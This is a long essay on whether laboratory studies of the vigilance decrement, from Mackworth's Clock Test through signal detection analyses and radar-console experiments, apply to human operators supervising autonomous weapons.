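# Whether laboratory vigilance findings apply to military operators

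## Vigilance, its decline, and the claim about weapon operators

In psychology, vigilance means keeping attention on a source of information for a long time to detect rare, unpredictable signals. Sentries, sailors on lookout and guards watching security cameras all do this. Laboratory studies since the 1940s have found that as a watch goes on, people report fewer signals or take longer to report them, and that much of the loss comes within the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

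The finding is relevant to weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own while a person watches and can stop them. The safety of this arrangement depends on the person noticing when something is going wrong. If people get worse at watching within half an hour, human supervision looks like a weak safeguard. It is harder to say whether the laboratory result supports that conclusion, because a subject waiting for a pointer to jump and a soldier at an air-defence console do different tasks under different pressures.

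### The radar patrols

The problem of declining vigilance came from military operations. During the Second World War, observers on British aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that revealed German submarines. Submarines they missed were free to attack Allied shipping. Judi See's *Vigilance* (2014), a review about sentry duty for Sandia National Laboratories, recounts that these observers missed blips more and more often as a patrol went on, although they seemed highly motivated. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the work of tank crews, adds that the observers had extensive training.

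The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out what was happening. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the psychology and neuroscience of vigilance, dates the commission to 1943. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Mackworth set out to determine how long a radar operator's shift should be. Such requests were common in wartime Britain, where the Medical Research Council had set up a personnel research committee for each of the armed services in 1939 (Waterson, *World War II and other historical influences*, 2011). Early in 1944 the Council also founded an applied psychology unit at Cambridge under Kenneth Craik. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit* count Mackworth's studies of prolonged watch-keeping among that unit's early work.

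### The Clock Test

Mackworth looked at the operators' working conditions and built a task that kept what he took to be their essentials. The subject sat in front of a white surface with no scale or reference marks, on which a black pointer six inches long moved in a circle, like the hand of a clock. The pointer moved 0.3 inch along the circumference every second. Now and then it moved 0.6 inch instead. This double jump was the signal, and the subject pressed a key when he saw it. The subjects were British service personnel, and in the main session they worked for two hours without a pause.

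Accounts differ slightly on how often the double jump occurred. Shalev gives twelve in twenty minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, a popular account, gives about twelve per half-hour. The two would agree if the twelve jumps fell within twenty minutes and were followed by ten minutes without any. On either figure, only about one movement in 100 to 150 was a signal.

Detections fell sharply between the first half-hour and the second, then more slowly until the end of the session. The National Academies put the early drop at about 10 percent after thirty minutes of watch. Mackworth published the result in 1948 and followed it with a monograph, *Researches on the measurement of human performance* (1950). Many later experiments with other tasks have found the same pattern. For the timing of the decline, the National Academies and See both rely on Warren Teichner's 1974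 figures, which show that it is typically complete 20 to 35 minutes into a session and that at least half of it happens within the first 15. In especially demanding tasks, the decline can appear in the first few minutes.

Curves of this shape can start at different levels of detection. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces three curves from different laboratories, all with about thirty signals an hour. In one, observers began by detecting roughly 85 percent of the signals and ended at about 75 percent. In the other two, they began at around 67 and 72 percent and ended a little above 50. The best group therefore still detected more signals after its decline than the other two had at the start. Because overall detection across a watch can vary a good deal between tasks that all produce a decrement, a commander who wants to know whether a post is safe needs to know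 both the overall level and the size of the decline.

Mackworth also varied the conditions. When subjects worked for half an hour, rested for half an hour and then worked again, their performance recovered fully. In another version they kept watch for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but detections rose sharply when the only message came, after an hour, urging them to try harder. In a third version they could see a second board on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. The experimenter warned them to expect more signals then, but this made no difference to their performance.

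Reviewers interpret the telephone result differently. Shalev calls the message motivating. *The vigilance decrement* treats the call as an interruption, lists it with the rest break and feedback on performance among the things that reduced or removed the decline, and reports that urging subjects to be especially attentive had no effect. The facts both give make it hard to tell whether the words or the ringing caused the improvement. The distinction matters for anyone who hopes that an operator's sense of danger will keep him alert, because the danger-zone briefing, the closest these experiments came to describing real stakes, made no difference.

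Mackworth's Clock Test is good evidence that a long, dull watch is enough by itself to produce a decline in detection. Someone flying a long patrol is also tired, cold and surrounded by noise, and any of these might make him miss a blip. Mackworth could remove such conditions in the laboratory, and the decline still appeared. The test is weaker evidence that dullness explains what went wrong over the Bay of Biscay. Testing that explanation requires field data, such as the wartime records of detection on long flights.

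### What later laboratories kept

Mackworth modelled his task on radar, and later experimenters modelled theirs on his. See lists four features of the Clock Test that researchers have come to treat as the defining marks of a vigilance task:

- The task is long and unbroken, with a duration of at least thirty minutes.
- The signals are weak, but an observer who has been alerted to them can perceive them clearly.
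- The signals are rare and come without warning.
- Nothing the observer does affects when the next signal comes or how likely it is.

A real post may differ on each of these points. The Clock Test delivered about two dozen signals an hour or more, whereas sentries, according to See, commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks without one significant signal. A laboratory cannot easily reproduce signals that rare, because a subject who meets no signals gives the experimenter nothing to score. The last feature on the list also fits many posts badly. An operator who challenges an unknown aircraft by radio, or moves a camera to look again, changes what he will see next, whereas pressing the key in the Clock Test changed nothing.

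A subject can also get around the task because it is so regular. In 1952 the psychologist Brian Shackel took the test on consecutive nights without sleep, and his scores did not get worse. According to Gizmodo, he paced the room instead of watching continuously, counted the clicks, and checked whether the pointer had gone a space further than his count. He was usually in time because the test allowed fifteen seconds for a response. One subject's results do not overturn a finding that many other experiments have repeated. His method also depended on a signal that stayed visible in the pointer's position and on a clock that ticked once a second, and few military displays have either.

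A hit is a signal that the observer correctly reports, and a false alarm is a non-signal that the observer wrongly reports as a signal. Experimenters have often counted only hits, and the decrement in its simplest form is a fall in hits over the watch. But an observer can score fewer hits because he sees the signals less well or because he has become more reluctant to report doubtful ones. To separate these causes, a researcher also needs to count false alarms and use the measures of signal detection theory, which combine hits and false alarms. The decrement also appears in response speed. *The vigilance decrement* cites a 1958 experiment in which responses slowed over a watch of forty to fifty minutes.

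The word "vigilance" has several meanings. Neurophysiologists use it for a level of wakefulness, and psychiatrists speak of hypervigilance in patients who see threats everywhere. Psychologists also differ among themselves. See treats vigilance and sustained attention as the same thing, while *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* keeps "sustained attention" for more intense and continuous work, such as driving through a city at rush hour, and "vigilance" for work more like driving on an empty motorway. For military purposes the narrow sense, watching for rare signals, is the useful one, because most of the experiments cited about weapon operators study that kind of watching. In that sense, a busy operator may not be doing a vigilance task at all.

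### The supervised weapon

Under on-the-loop oversight, a weapon system can select and engage targets without human approval for each attack, while a human watches and can stop it. The American Patriot missile battery, which defends against aircraft and missiles, has an automatic mode that works this way. In that mode, the system can classify an object on its radar as a threat and fire at it unless the crew at the console intervenes.

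The terms for laboratory performance can be applied to such a crew, though they fit imperfectly. The signal is an engagement that ought not to happen, such as one against a friendly aircraft. A hit is stopping it, and a false alarm is stopping an engagement that was justified, which may let a real missile through. See's table of real-world vigilance problems includes a 2003 case in which a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, in part because false tracks cluttered the system's display and made detection harder for the operators. The case is an odd example of a vigilance failure, because the fault lay at least partly in the display. See's entry also gives no time on watch, so the case cannot show that the operators' attention had declined.

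In laboratory vigilance tasks, detection falls as time on watch increases, often within half an hour. The argument about weapons is that supervising a weapon on the loop is a vigilance task, so the supervisor's detection will also fall, and a human who has been at the console for some time offers less protection than the arrangement assumes.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that supervising a weapon is a vigilance task like those studied in the laboratory. Both involve long waits for something rare, but critics of the argument have three main objections to the comparison. First, an operator will make more effort to stay alert because people may die if he misses a threat or a mistaken attack, while a laboratory subject loses nothing by missing a double jump. Second, an operator usually works beside teammates and under superiors, who can talk to him, check what he sees and take over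 when he tires. Third, his display has many objects to follow and interpret, which may hold his attention better than a blank dial with one pointer.

See cites critics from 1965 to 1987 who doubted that laboratory results transfer to real monitoring, including Teichner, whose timing of the decrement reviewers still quote. See also reports a general belief among researchers that the results do apply. The wartime story counts somewhat against the objection about stakes, because the radar observers had every reason to try and their performance reportedly still declined.

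Even if the objections failed, the argument would show only that the supervisor will get worse, not whether the supervisor is good enough, which is what a commander or a lawyer wants to know. Someone who starts at a very high level may decline and still catch nearly everything that matters, while someone who never declines may be useless as a safeguard because they miss half the mistaken engagements from the first minute.

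Judging the argument requires knowing first what declines in the laboratory, because an observer who can no longer tell signals from non-signals needs a different remedy from one who sees them but hesitates to report them. The next step is to compare the operator's task with the laboratory task, feature by feature, and then to ask how stakes and teammates affect performance, especially whether they prevent the decline or only raise the overall level. The answers can be checked against data from military watchkeepers and from civilian professionals who do similar work. The task of overseeing a weapon comes last because the overseer must notice that the machine has chosen wrongly and stop it in time, which may have little in common with spotting a faint blip.

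## Finding out what declines in the laboratory

Reviewers who say that the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes are quoting Teichner's 1974 synthesis. His earlier report for the US Office of Naval Research, *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972), describes the kind of evidence behind such figures. He collected 37 studies published between 1950 and 1971 and looked for a few simple curves that would fit them all. He kept to tasks in which the subject watched a small, uncluttered area for one kind of visual signal and did not know when it would come. Detection depended mainly on how well people detected the signal at the outset, how long they had watched, and whether the signal was static, like a spot of light, or moving, like a pointer. With static signals the loss was complete in about 35 minutes and "small in amount". Moving signals brought larger losses, which he assumed were due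 to tired eyes. Mackworth's jumping pointer is a moving signal, so if Teichner was right, some of the decline in the most famous vigilance experiment came from tired eyes rather than a loss of attention.

None of the studies Teichner reviewed was really acceptable by his own criteria, so he relaxed the criteria to have something to work with. Most experimenters gave their subjects very little practice and tested them only once or twice. Few measured how well a fresh subject could detect the signal, which is needed to tell how far performance has fallen. Many reported detections in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, and averaging over blocks that long hides the steepest part of the decline. He also left out displays with several targets or distracting clutter, where he thought decrements were less common.

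Later experiments differ widely in the size and speed of the decline. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a task in which images appear for 0.8 seconds each and the subject responds to the one in ten that stays for 1.12 seconds. Detections fall within three minutes. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, compare their own experiment with two earlier ones that also required mental arithmetic with numbers on a screen. In the experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, where at most 2 percent of the items were signals, hits fell by roughly 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. In several tasks that Warm and colleagues ran in 1984, with at most 10 percent signals, hits fell by 10 points or more between the first 20 minutes and the next 20. In the new experiment,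 with 20 percent signals, they fell by about one point over 12 minutes, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The decline was smaller where signals were more common, but the tasks differed in other ways too, so the rarity of signals may be only part of the explanation.

### Two ways to lose the same hits

Signal detection theory distinguishes an observer who has become worse at seeing signals from one who has become more reluctant to report them. The theory assumes that every item on a display gives the observer some evidence that it is a signal. Signals give more evidence on average than non-signals, but the amount varies, so a faint signal sometimes gives less evidence than a misleading non-signal. In the simplest version, the evidence from each kind of item follows a bell curve, and the two curves overlap and have the same width. The observer reports a signal whenever the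 evidence passes a cut-off.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the peaks. A positive c means that the observer demands more evidence than a neutral one would. If Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

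hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

An experimenter who has counted both hits and false alarms can solve these formulas for d′ and c. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) and c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

An observer who starts a watch with a d′ of 2.5 and a c of 0.5 has a hit rate of Φ(0.75), or 77 percent, and a false alarm rate of Φ(−1.75), or 4 percent. If he reports only 60 percent of the signals half an hour later, either of the two states in the table could be the cause.

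| State of the observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 77% | 4% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Later, demanding more evidence | 60% | 1.2% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Later, telling signals apart less well | 60% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.75 |

(The value of c changes in the last row because the signal curve has moved closer to the other and taken the midpoint with it. The cut-off itself has not moved relative to the non-signals.)

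Over 1,000 non-signals, the observer who has become stricter raises about 12 false alarms instead of 40, a benefit that the observer whose sensitivity has dropped does not get. A commander would want to treat them differently. The stricter observer can still see the signals, and he may report more of them if someone tells him that misses matter more than false alarms, or gives him feedback on what he has missed. The same advice could raise the less sensitive observer's hit rate, but with a d′ of 2.0 he would raise false alarms on nearly 11 percent of non-signals if he got back to 77 percent hits. He needs a clearer signal, a slower stream of items or a replacement.

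A strict criterion need not be a fault. If 2 percent of items are signals, a miss is no worse than a false alarm, and d′ is 2.5, the observer makes the fewest errors by setting c at about 1.56, where he reports only 38 percent of the signals.

Observers do seem to adopt a stricter criterion as they learn how rare signals are. In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig re-analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for the idea that subjects report signals too often at first and then bring their reports into line with the true rate. Laboratory training encourages this early over-reporting because, as Teichner noted, experimenters usually present signals much more often in training than in the test. Part of the decrement may therefore come from subjects correcting an expectation that the experimenter created. An operator who has stood the same watch for a year has presumably lost that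 expectation, and he might show no decline for the unwelcome reason that his criterion was already strict when he sat down.

### When sensitivity itself falls

As soon as researchers applied the theory, they disagreed about which change occurs. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory reported that the criterion became stricter over a watch while d′ held steady. In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose subjects watched for brief pauses in the movement of a clock hand, reported that d′ fell. *The vigilance decrement* traces the disagreement through the next decades. A clue came in 1965, when Jane Mackworth found that subjects watching for brighter flashes lost sensitivity if the ordinary flashes came quickly but not if they came slowly. By 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had reviewed some 30 further studies, about half of them from industry. He concluded that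 the criterion consistently became stricter with time on watch and that sensitivity was not very likely to fall. Where the fall was statistically significant, it was about 20 percent.

In *Memory load and event rate control sensitivity decrements in sustained attention* (*Science*, 1979), Raja Parasuraman tried to specify when sensitivity falls. Event rate is the number of items, signals and non-signals together, that the observer must inspect per minute. A successive task loads memory because the observer has to compare each item with a remembered standard. In a simultaneous task, each item contains everything needed for the judgement.

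In the first experiment, listeners heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some did a simultaneous task, listening for a tone inside one of a series of noise bursts. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than the rest, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice a minute at the fast rate, so they made up the same share of the sounds. Listeners rated their confidence after every sound, which let Parasuraman estimate sensitivity much better than he could have from yes or no answers. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as they would if everyone had become stricter. Sensitivity fell only among those who listened for louder tones at the fast rate.

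A second experiment used three visual tasks, and again sensitivity fell only in the one that required a comparison with memory. Parasuraman concluded that the decline reflects a loss of sensitivity only if the task loads memory and events come rapidly, and otherwise reflects a change of criterion. Swets counted 24 or more items a minute as rapid. Even then, sensitivity might not fall. *The vigilance decrement* also questions whether memory is the cause. The signal, a slightly louder tone, closely resembles the tones before it, so a listener who had grown used to those tones might also respond less to the signal.

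A larger body of evidence later made this rule less clear-cut. In 1995 Judi See, who later wrote the Sandia review of sentry duty, published a meta-analysis with three colleagues. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the scatter in the scores. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, and the average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, measured in units of scatter rather than d′. They concluded that loss of sensitivity was "much more prevalent than previously believed".

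Event rate still mattered in their analysis, but its effect depended on the kind of judgement. When observers compared a physical quantity such as brightness with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest, around 60 events a minute. It rose to about 0.5 when they judged letters or numbers without relying on memory. For physical judgements that did not rely on memory, and letter or number judgements that did, faster events went with slightly smaller losses. Applying the result to a military console therefore requires knowing what kind of judgement the operator makes as well as how fast the events come.

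### When there are no false alarms to count

Any estimate of sensitivity depends on the false alarm rate, and in many vigilance experiments there are almost no false alarms. Suppose the signals are easy to see, with a true d′ of 4.5, and c rises from 1.5 to 2.0 over the watch. Hits fall from 77 to 60 percent, as before. The true false alarm rate stays below one in 10,000, so among 400 non-signals in each half of the watch the observer will very probably make no false alarms. The experimenter cannot compute d′ from a rate of zero, because z of zero is infinite. A common correction is to count half a false alarm instead of none. The calculated d′ then falls from about 3.8 in the first half to 3.3 in the second, although the observer's true sensitivity has not changed.

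Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument against the received view in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (2016), and added an experiment. Subjects watched a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the second group, some of the other words were lures, which named animals without four legs. The lures were meant to draw false alarms and appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers counted responses to all non-targets, both groups appeared to lose sensitivity and to become stricter about responding. When they compared targets only with lures, the second group still became stricter but showed no loss of sensitivity. They concluded that the usual belief in a sensitivity loss "has little basis in empirical fact".

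In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (2017), Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues objected to both the argument and the experiment. Their most technical objection was that lures create three kinds of item instead of two. The theory then needs three bell curves and two cut-offs, so a d′ that compares only lures with targets does not describe the whole task. Subjects also still had to read a long run of ordinary words, which could have worn down their ability to tell lures from targets. The task lasted 12 minutes, tested word meanings rather than perception, and ran online, where subjects could take part anywhere and with anyone in the room. Fraulini and colleagues accepted that scarce false alarms are a limitation of the theory. But they pointed out that this scarcity also distorts estimates of the criterion, so it cannot by itself prove that the change was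 in the criterion.

The critics then ran the word task in a laboratory with 130 people. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, Hancock, Szalma and colleagues (2019) obtained the same results as Thomson, Besner and Smilek when they used corrected measures and measures that make fewer assumptions about the bell curves. This largely resolves the worry about online testing, at least for this task, but it doesn't address the objection about three kinds of item.

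Other evidence, which doesn't rely on lures, supports the warning about scarce false alarms. In a large 2021 comparison of laboratory and online testing, Luna and colleagues found a decline in sensitivity only among people whose false alarm rate started close to zero. In the same year, McCarley and colleagues simulated observers to test A′, an alternative to d′ that researchers have often preferred because it seems to need fewer assumptions. They found that A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if the observer's true sensitivity stays constant. A stricter criterion can therefore look like a loss of sensitivity under A′ too. Both problems could affect See's meta-analysis, which could only pool the measures that earlier experimenters had reported. Its average may well be too high, but working out by how much would require the original data.

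Thomson, Besner and Smilek's conclusion still goes too far. *The vigilance decrement* judges it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss entirely, and Parasuraman's first experiment is a good reason to agree. His listeners rated their confidence, so he did not have to depend on a handful of false alarms.

### Moments of not watching at all

Both explanations so far assume that the observer takes in every item. He may also lapse, which means that for a moment he is not taking in the display at all, perhaps because he is daydreaming or briefly asleep. Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, but standard signal detection theory has no place for it. Researchers can add one. If the observer lapses on a share λ of the items, and during a lapse says "signal" with probability g regardless of what is there, then:

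hit rate = (1 − λ) × Φ(d′/2 − c) + λ × g

false alarm rate = (1 − λ) × Φ(−d′/2 − c) + λ × g

If the earlier observer, with a d′ of 2.5 and a c of 0.5, now lapses on 23 percent of items and never responds during a lapse, his hits fall from 77 to 60 percent and his false alarms from 4 to 3.1 percent. An experimenter who ignored lapses would calculate a d′ of 2.1 and a c of 0.8, and would report that the observer had become less sensitive and somewhat stricter. But whenever he is watching, he sees and judges just as he did at the start. A rest, an alarm that calls him back to the screen or a second observer might solve his problem, while a sharper display would help much less.

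Hit and false alarm rates are only two numbers, too few to determine four unknowns. Researchers therefore vary the strength of the signal and plot how often the observer says "signal" at each strength. The plot is usually an S-shaped curve whose left-to-right position reflects the criterion and whose steepness reflects sensitivity. Observers who lapse sometimes miss even the most obvious signals, which lowers the top of the curve, and their guesses during lapses raise the bottom. McCarley and Yamani used this method with 99 young adults in 2021 and found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses late in the watch. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied it to Luna's data a year later, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity.

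Gyles and colleagues built a related model for a task with numbers rather than faint sights or sounds. They told subjects to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit readings appeared, and the subject pressed a key if together they suggested malicious activity. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, with enough scatter that a single reading was weak evidence, so the best strategy was to estimate the average of the four. A fifth of the trials showed malicious activity. The researchers recruited 200 people online, excluded 20 who scored too poorly, and compared the first four minutes of a 12-minute watch with the last four.

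Hits, false alarms and response times hardly changed, but in the model the estimated lapse rate rose from about 5 to 7 percent of trials, and subjects became less inclined to guess "signal" during a lapse. Their estimates of the average also became more accurate, perhaps through practice. The changes in lapses and guessing alone would have cut hits by about 1.4 percentage points, and the better estimates alone would have raised them by about one point.

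Unusually, the cut-off did not move, probably because the instructions had told subjects that normal readings generally fell below 500 and malicious ones above it, which gave them a number to remember as the boundary. The experiment was also short and its signals were frequent, and the researchers contrast their result with the 35-point fall among Claypoole's subjects. The result is good evidence that a decline in attention can leave overall detection almost unchanged, but it does not suggest that declines are generally small.

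### Where citations go wrong

If observers' detections fall from 77 to 60 percent in half an hour, the cause could be a stricter criterion, a loss of sensitivity or a rise in lapses. A briefing paper on autonomous weapons could not conclude from these figures alone that operators lose the ability to recognise threats. Telling the explanations apart requires the false alarm data from the original experiment, and enough false alarms to be informative. In 1970 Swets and Kristofferson advised experimenters to aim for a false alarm rate above 2 percent and a d′ between 1 and 2, which also serve as a rough test of a published study. If false alarms were close to zero, the safest description is that people reported fewer signals over time, for reasons the experiment could not identify.

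Another mistake is to treat a group's average as a limit on every individual. The subjects are often young and new to the task; in the number task, their mean age was under 23 and they had practised for a few minutes. A group that loses 10 percentage points on average might consist of people who each lost 10, or of a quarter who lost 40 and the rest who lost nothing. The difference would matter greatly to a military service that selects and trains its operators. The average cannot show what the best observer in the group could do or that a particular operator is immune.

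Practice further complicates the comparison. Teichner cites two experiments in which practice considerably reduced the proportion of missed signals, and at a 1961 symposium a researcher described subjects who scored more hits and fewer false alarms from one day to the next. Broadbent explained that their sensitivity had increased, since a change of criterion would have moved hits and false alarms in the same direction. A trained operator may therefore start from a higher level than a student does, but this doesn't show that he declines less. Teichner, who had been a subject in a number of these experiments, suspected that his motivation fell with each new session, and that past some point the loss would outweigh what he had learned.

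## Comparing the operator's display with the laboratory display

Once it is clear what an experiment measured, the next step is to compare its task with the military post, one feature at a time. The most important features are how strong signals are, how long they last, how many places they could appear in, how fast items arrive, and whether the operator can act on what he sees.

The comparison can use Mackworth's clock as the laboratory task and, as a stand-in for an air-defence console, a simulation that the psychologist Jack Adams and his colleagues at the University of Illinois built for the US Air Force. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) reports the full series of experiments. Aircraft symbols moved slowly across a round glass screen 22 inches wide, which represented 1,000 miles of airspace. Each symbol carried the letter G and a three-digit number. The signal was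 a change from G to F, and the F stayed on for 20 seconds.

| Feature | Mackworth's clock | Simulated air-defence console | Drone video feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things to watch | One pointer | 6 or 36 aircraft symbols | One or more moving pictures, each with many objects |
| Signal | A jump of 0.6 inch instead of 0.3 | A letter changes from G to F | A person, vehicle or action that matters, often not specified in advance |
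| Strength | Weak, but visible to an alerted observer | Obvious to anyone looking at the right symbol | Anything from obvious to barely visible |
| Duration | One movement | 20 seconds | As long as the object stays in the picture |
| Event rate | 60 movements a minute, set by the clock | No fixed rate; the eyes set the pace | No fixed rate; the picture is continuous |
| Frequency of signals | At least two dozen an hour | 12 or 60 an hour | Unpredictable, and perhaps none in a shift |
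| Operator's action | Presses a key, which changes nothing | Reports the aircraft, and in some versions classifies it | Can move the camera, zoom in or ask someone else |
| Length of watch | 2 hours | 3 hours | A working shift |

The drone column describes video surveillance in general, so a particular post may differ. A real air-defence console also differs from the simulated one, mainly because signals may be far rarer.

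The clock and the console differ on almost every row of the table. An observer who looks away from the clock for a second can miss the double jump and then has only the pointer's position to go by, whereas one who looks away from the console for five seconds still has 15 seconds to find the F. The previous section described how the effect of event rate depends on the kind of judgement, but the console has no stream of items to count. The nearest equivalent is the number of symbols the operator has to check before he is likely to find a signal.

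A drone feed can resemble either task. A man crossing a road may be in the picture for four seconds, while a parked lorry may be there all afternoon. The operator can also point the camera back at something doubtful, but then loses sight of everything else. It is therefore better to fill in the table separately for each kind of signal that matters than once for the whole post.

### Whether the laboratory misleads

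Researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civil air traffic control, ran several experiments on this problem in the 1970s. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977) summarise earlier criticisms in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*. In 1960 E. Elliott noted that no study that closely simulated radar or sonar search had found the classical decline, which is steep at first and then levels off. Performance sometimes worsened slowly over a two-hour watch, but more often it didn't worsen at all. Later critics pointed out that modern operators look for clear, lasting signals among many objects and then make complicated decisions about them.

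A. W. Kibler made the best-known version of this argument in 1965. According to *A Comparison of the Vigilance Performance of Men and Women* (Thackray, Touchstone and Bailey, 1978), he held that complex monitoring differs from simple vigilance tasks in so many ways that nobody should generalise from one to the other without checking. Kibler's argument leaves open the possibility that operators' vigilance declines as much as that of laboratory subjects, or more.

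The laboratory setting can also be criticised as artificial. Subjects watch a pointer for no purpose, and a two-hour experiment may reveal little about a six-hour watch. Laboratories also offer unusually little stimulation. Adams deliberately minimised it by using a sound-treated room and withholding feedback during the test, and the FAA researchers took away their subjects' wristwatches. But these differences do not all favour the operator. A longer watch leaves more time for performance to decline, and a real control room adds noise, fatigue and interruptions as well as company and purpose.

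The main defence of laboratory research is that its basic findings have held up in other settings. See cites Drury and Wang's 1986 review of research on industrial inspection, in which workers look for faulty products. The effects of defect rate, defect type and product complexity carried over well from experiments to factories. See also points to a growing number of vigilance studies that use realistic material, and concludes that their results had not differed significantly from the traditional findings.

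The inspection evidence is good support for predicting the direction of an effect. If inspectors miss more defects when defects are rare, console operators will probably miss more signals when signals are rare. The evidence is weaker support for predicting how large a decline will be or when it will begin. Judging one product after another is also much closer to a laboratory task than searching a screen of aircraft is.

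Some evidence suggests that simple and complex monitoring call on different abilities. In a 1973 experiment with 220 men and 220 women, the men detected about 10 percent more signals throughout a simple one-hour watch. Thackray and colleagues found no difference between the sexes when they gave 26 men and 26 women a complex radar display, though their sample was too small to rule out a modest one. They also cite a statistical analysis in which scores on simple monitoring tasks reflected one ability when people did the tasks alone and another when people had to combine them with other work. If the abilities differ, a service that selected console operators by their scores on a clock test might select the wrong people.

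### The Illinois air-defence experiments

The idea that operators' performance declines less with richer displays comes largely from Adams's results. In the first experiment, 24 people each watched six aircraft symbols in two three-hour sessions. Signals came every minute on average in one session and every five minutes in the other. Half the people only had to report a change by pressing the F button and the aircraft's number. The other half also had to decide whether the aircraft was above or below the centre line of the screen and whether its number was odd or even.

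People detected at least 96 percent of signals in every condition, so Adams measured how long they took to respond. Those who only reported the change became slower over the three hours, while those who also made a decision did not. Signal frequency made no reliable difference.

In the second experiment, 60 people watched either 6 or 36 symbols, again with or without a decision to make. Watching 36 symbols made people slower from the start, but it did not make them slow down more over the session than watching 6 did. Once again, the slowing was statistically reliable only among people who had no decision to make.

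Across the series, the slowing never exceeded two seconds over a session and was almost always less than one. Adams concluded that the decline was "small and no serious threat to most man-machine systems". He limited this conclusion to displays that show letters and numbers and have signals lasting several seconds, and accepted that damaging declines occur when signals are faint and brief.

Adams thought that making decisions keeps people alert because it is stimulating. His later work gave this explanation mixed support. In another experiment, people had to remember the last number shown at each of four displays and report it when a new number appeared. This was also mentally demanding, yet they slowed down as much as people who only pressed a button.

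Adams also predicted that performance would be unlikely to decline at all in operators whose jobs involve decisions. The experiments don't justify this much confidence. Every signal in the experiments required a decision, and signals came at least every few minutes on average. An operator on a quiet night may have nothing to decide for hours, so whatever kept his subjects alert could be missing when a lapse is most likely.

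Two further experiments in the series addressed the effect of practice, which the earlier studies left open. In each, 12 people watched for three hours a day on nine consecutive days and once more after a week's rest. The slowing did not build up from one day to the next. With more than thirty symbols on the screen, people detected signals faster each day until about the seventh, but they still slowed down within most sessions.

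Feedback had a similar effect. After each response, one group of 15 people heard how their time compared with their own best average. They were faster than two other groups and stayed faster through two further sessions without feedback. However, responses still slowed within each session.

People also took longer to notice a change in an aircraft symbol when it stood apart from a cluster of the other five, and this delay grew as the session went on. A commander worried mainly about a single aircraft approaching from an unexpected direction would not see this delay in average response times.

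### Four, eight and sixteen aircraft

Thackray and colleagues at the FAA wanted to know whether people could supervise a future air traffic system that did most of the work itself. They built a console resembling a controller's and divided 48 male students into three equal groups, which watched 4, 8 or 16 aircraft for two hours. Each aircraft had a block of text beside it with its identity, altitude and speed, and the display updated the positions every six seconds. The signal was an altitude of 999, which appeared ten times every half-hour and stayed for up to a minute. The students had three minutes of practice.

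The participants missed only one of the 1,920 signals. The average time to detect one was 2.5 seconds with 4 aircraft, 3.7 seconds with 8 and 7.6 seconds with 16. Only the group with 16 aircraft became reliably slower during the session. A small decline could easily go undetected with 16 people per group, so the groups with 4 and 8 aircraft may also have slowed slightly.

In the group with 16 aircraft, most of the change came from the students' longest delays, which averaged 17 seconds in the first half-hour and 23 seconds in the last. The shortest delays did not reliably change. The researchers took this as a sign of lapses in attention. Recordings showed that some students partly closed their eyes while a signal was on the screen, but only for 2.4 seconds on average, too short to account for such long delays.

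Boredom doesn't explain the difference between the groups either. All three rated themselves more bored, more tired and less attentive as the session went on, by about the same amount. At the end they still described themselves as only slightly bored and reasonably attentive, so asking an operator how alert he feels may not reveal that his slowest responses are getting slower.

The 1978 study of men and women used the same task with 16 aircraft and found the same growth in delays. The shortest delays also rose reliably, perhaps because the larger sample could reveal a smaller change. Lapses may therefore explain only part of the growth.

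In Thackray and Touchstone (1979), *Visual Search Performance During Simulated Radar Observation With and Without a Sweepline*, 28 people watched for any altitude above 55,000 feet or below 15,000, so they had to read and judge each number instead of looking for 999. Detection took 12.1 seconds on average, compared with 7.6 in the two earlier studies. People missed 6 of 560 signals in the first hour and 16 of 560 in the second.

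Thackray and Touchstone also recorded horizontal eye movements in the 30 seconds before each response. People's eyes moved just as often before their slowest detections as before their fastest. The researchers suggest that people sometimes looked straight at a changed altitude without recognising it as a signal. They couldn't confirm this because the recordings did not show where on the screen people were looking, but studies of pilots and radiologists have reported the same kind of failure.

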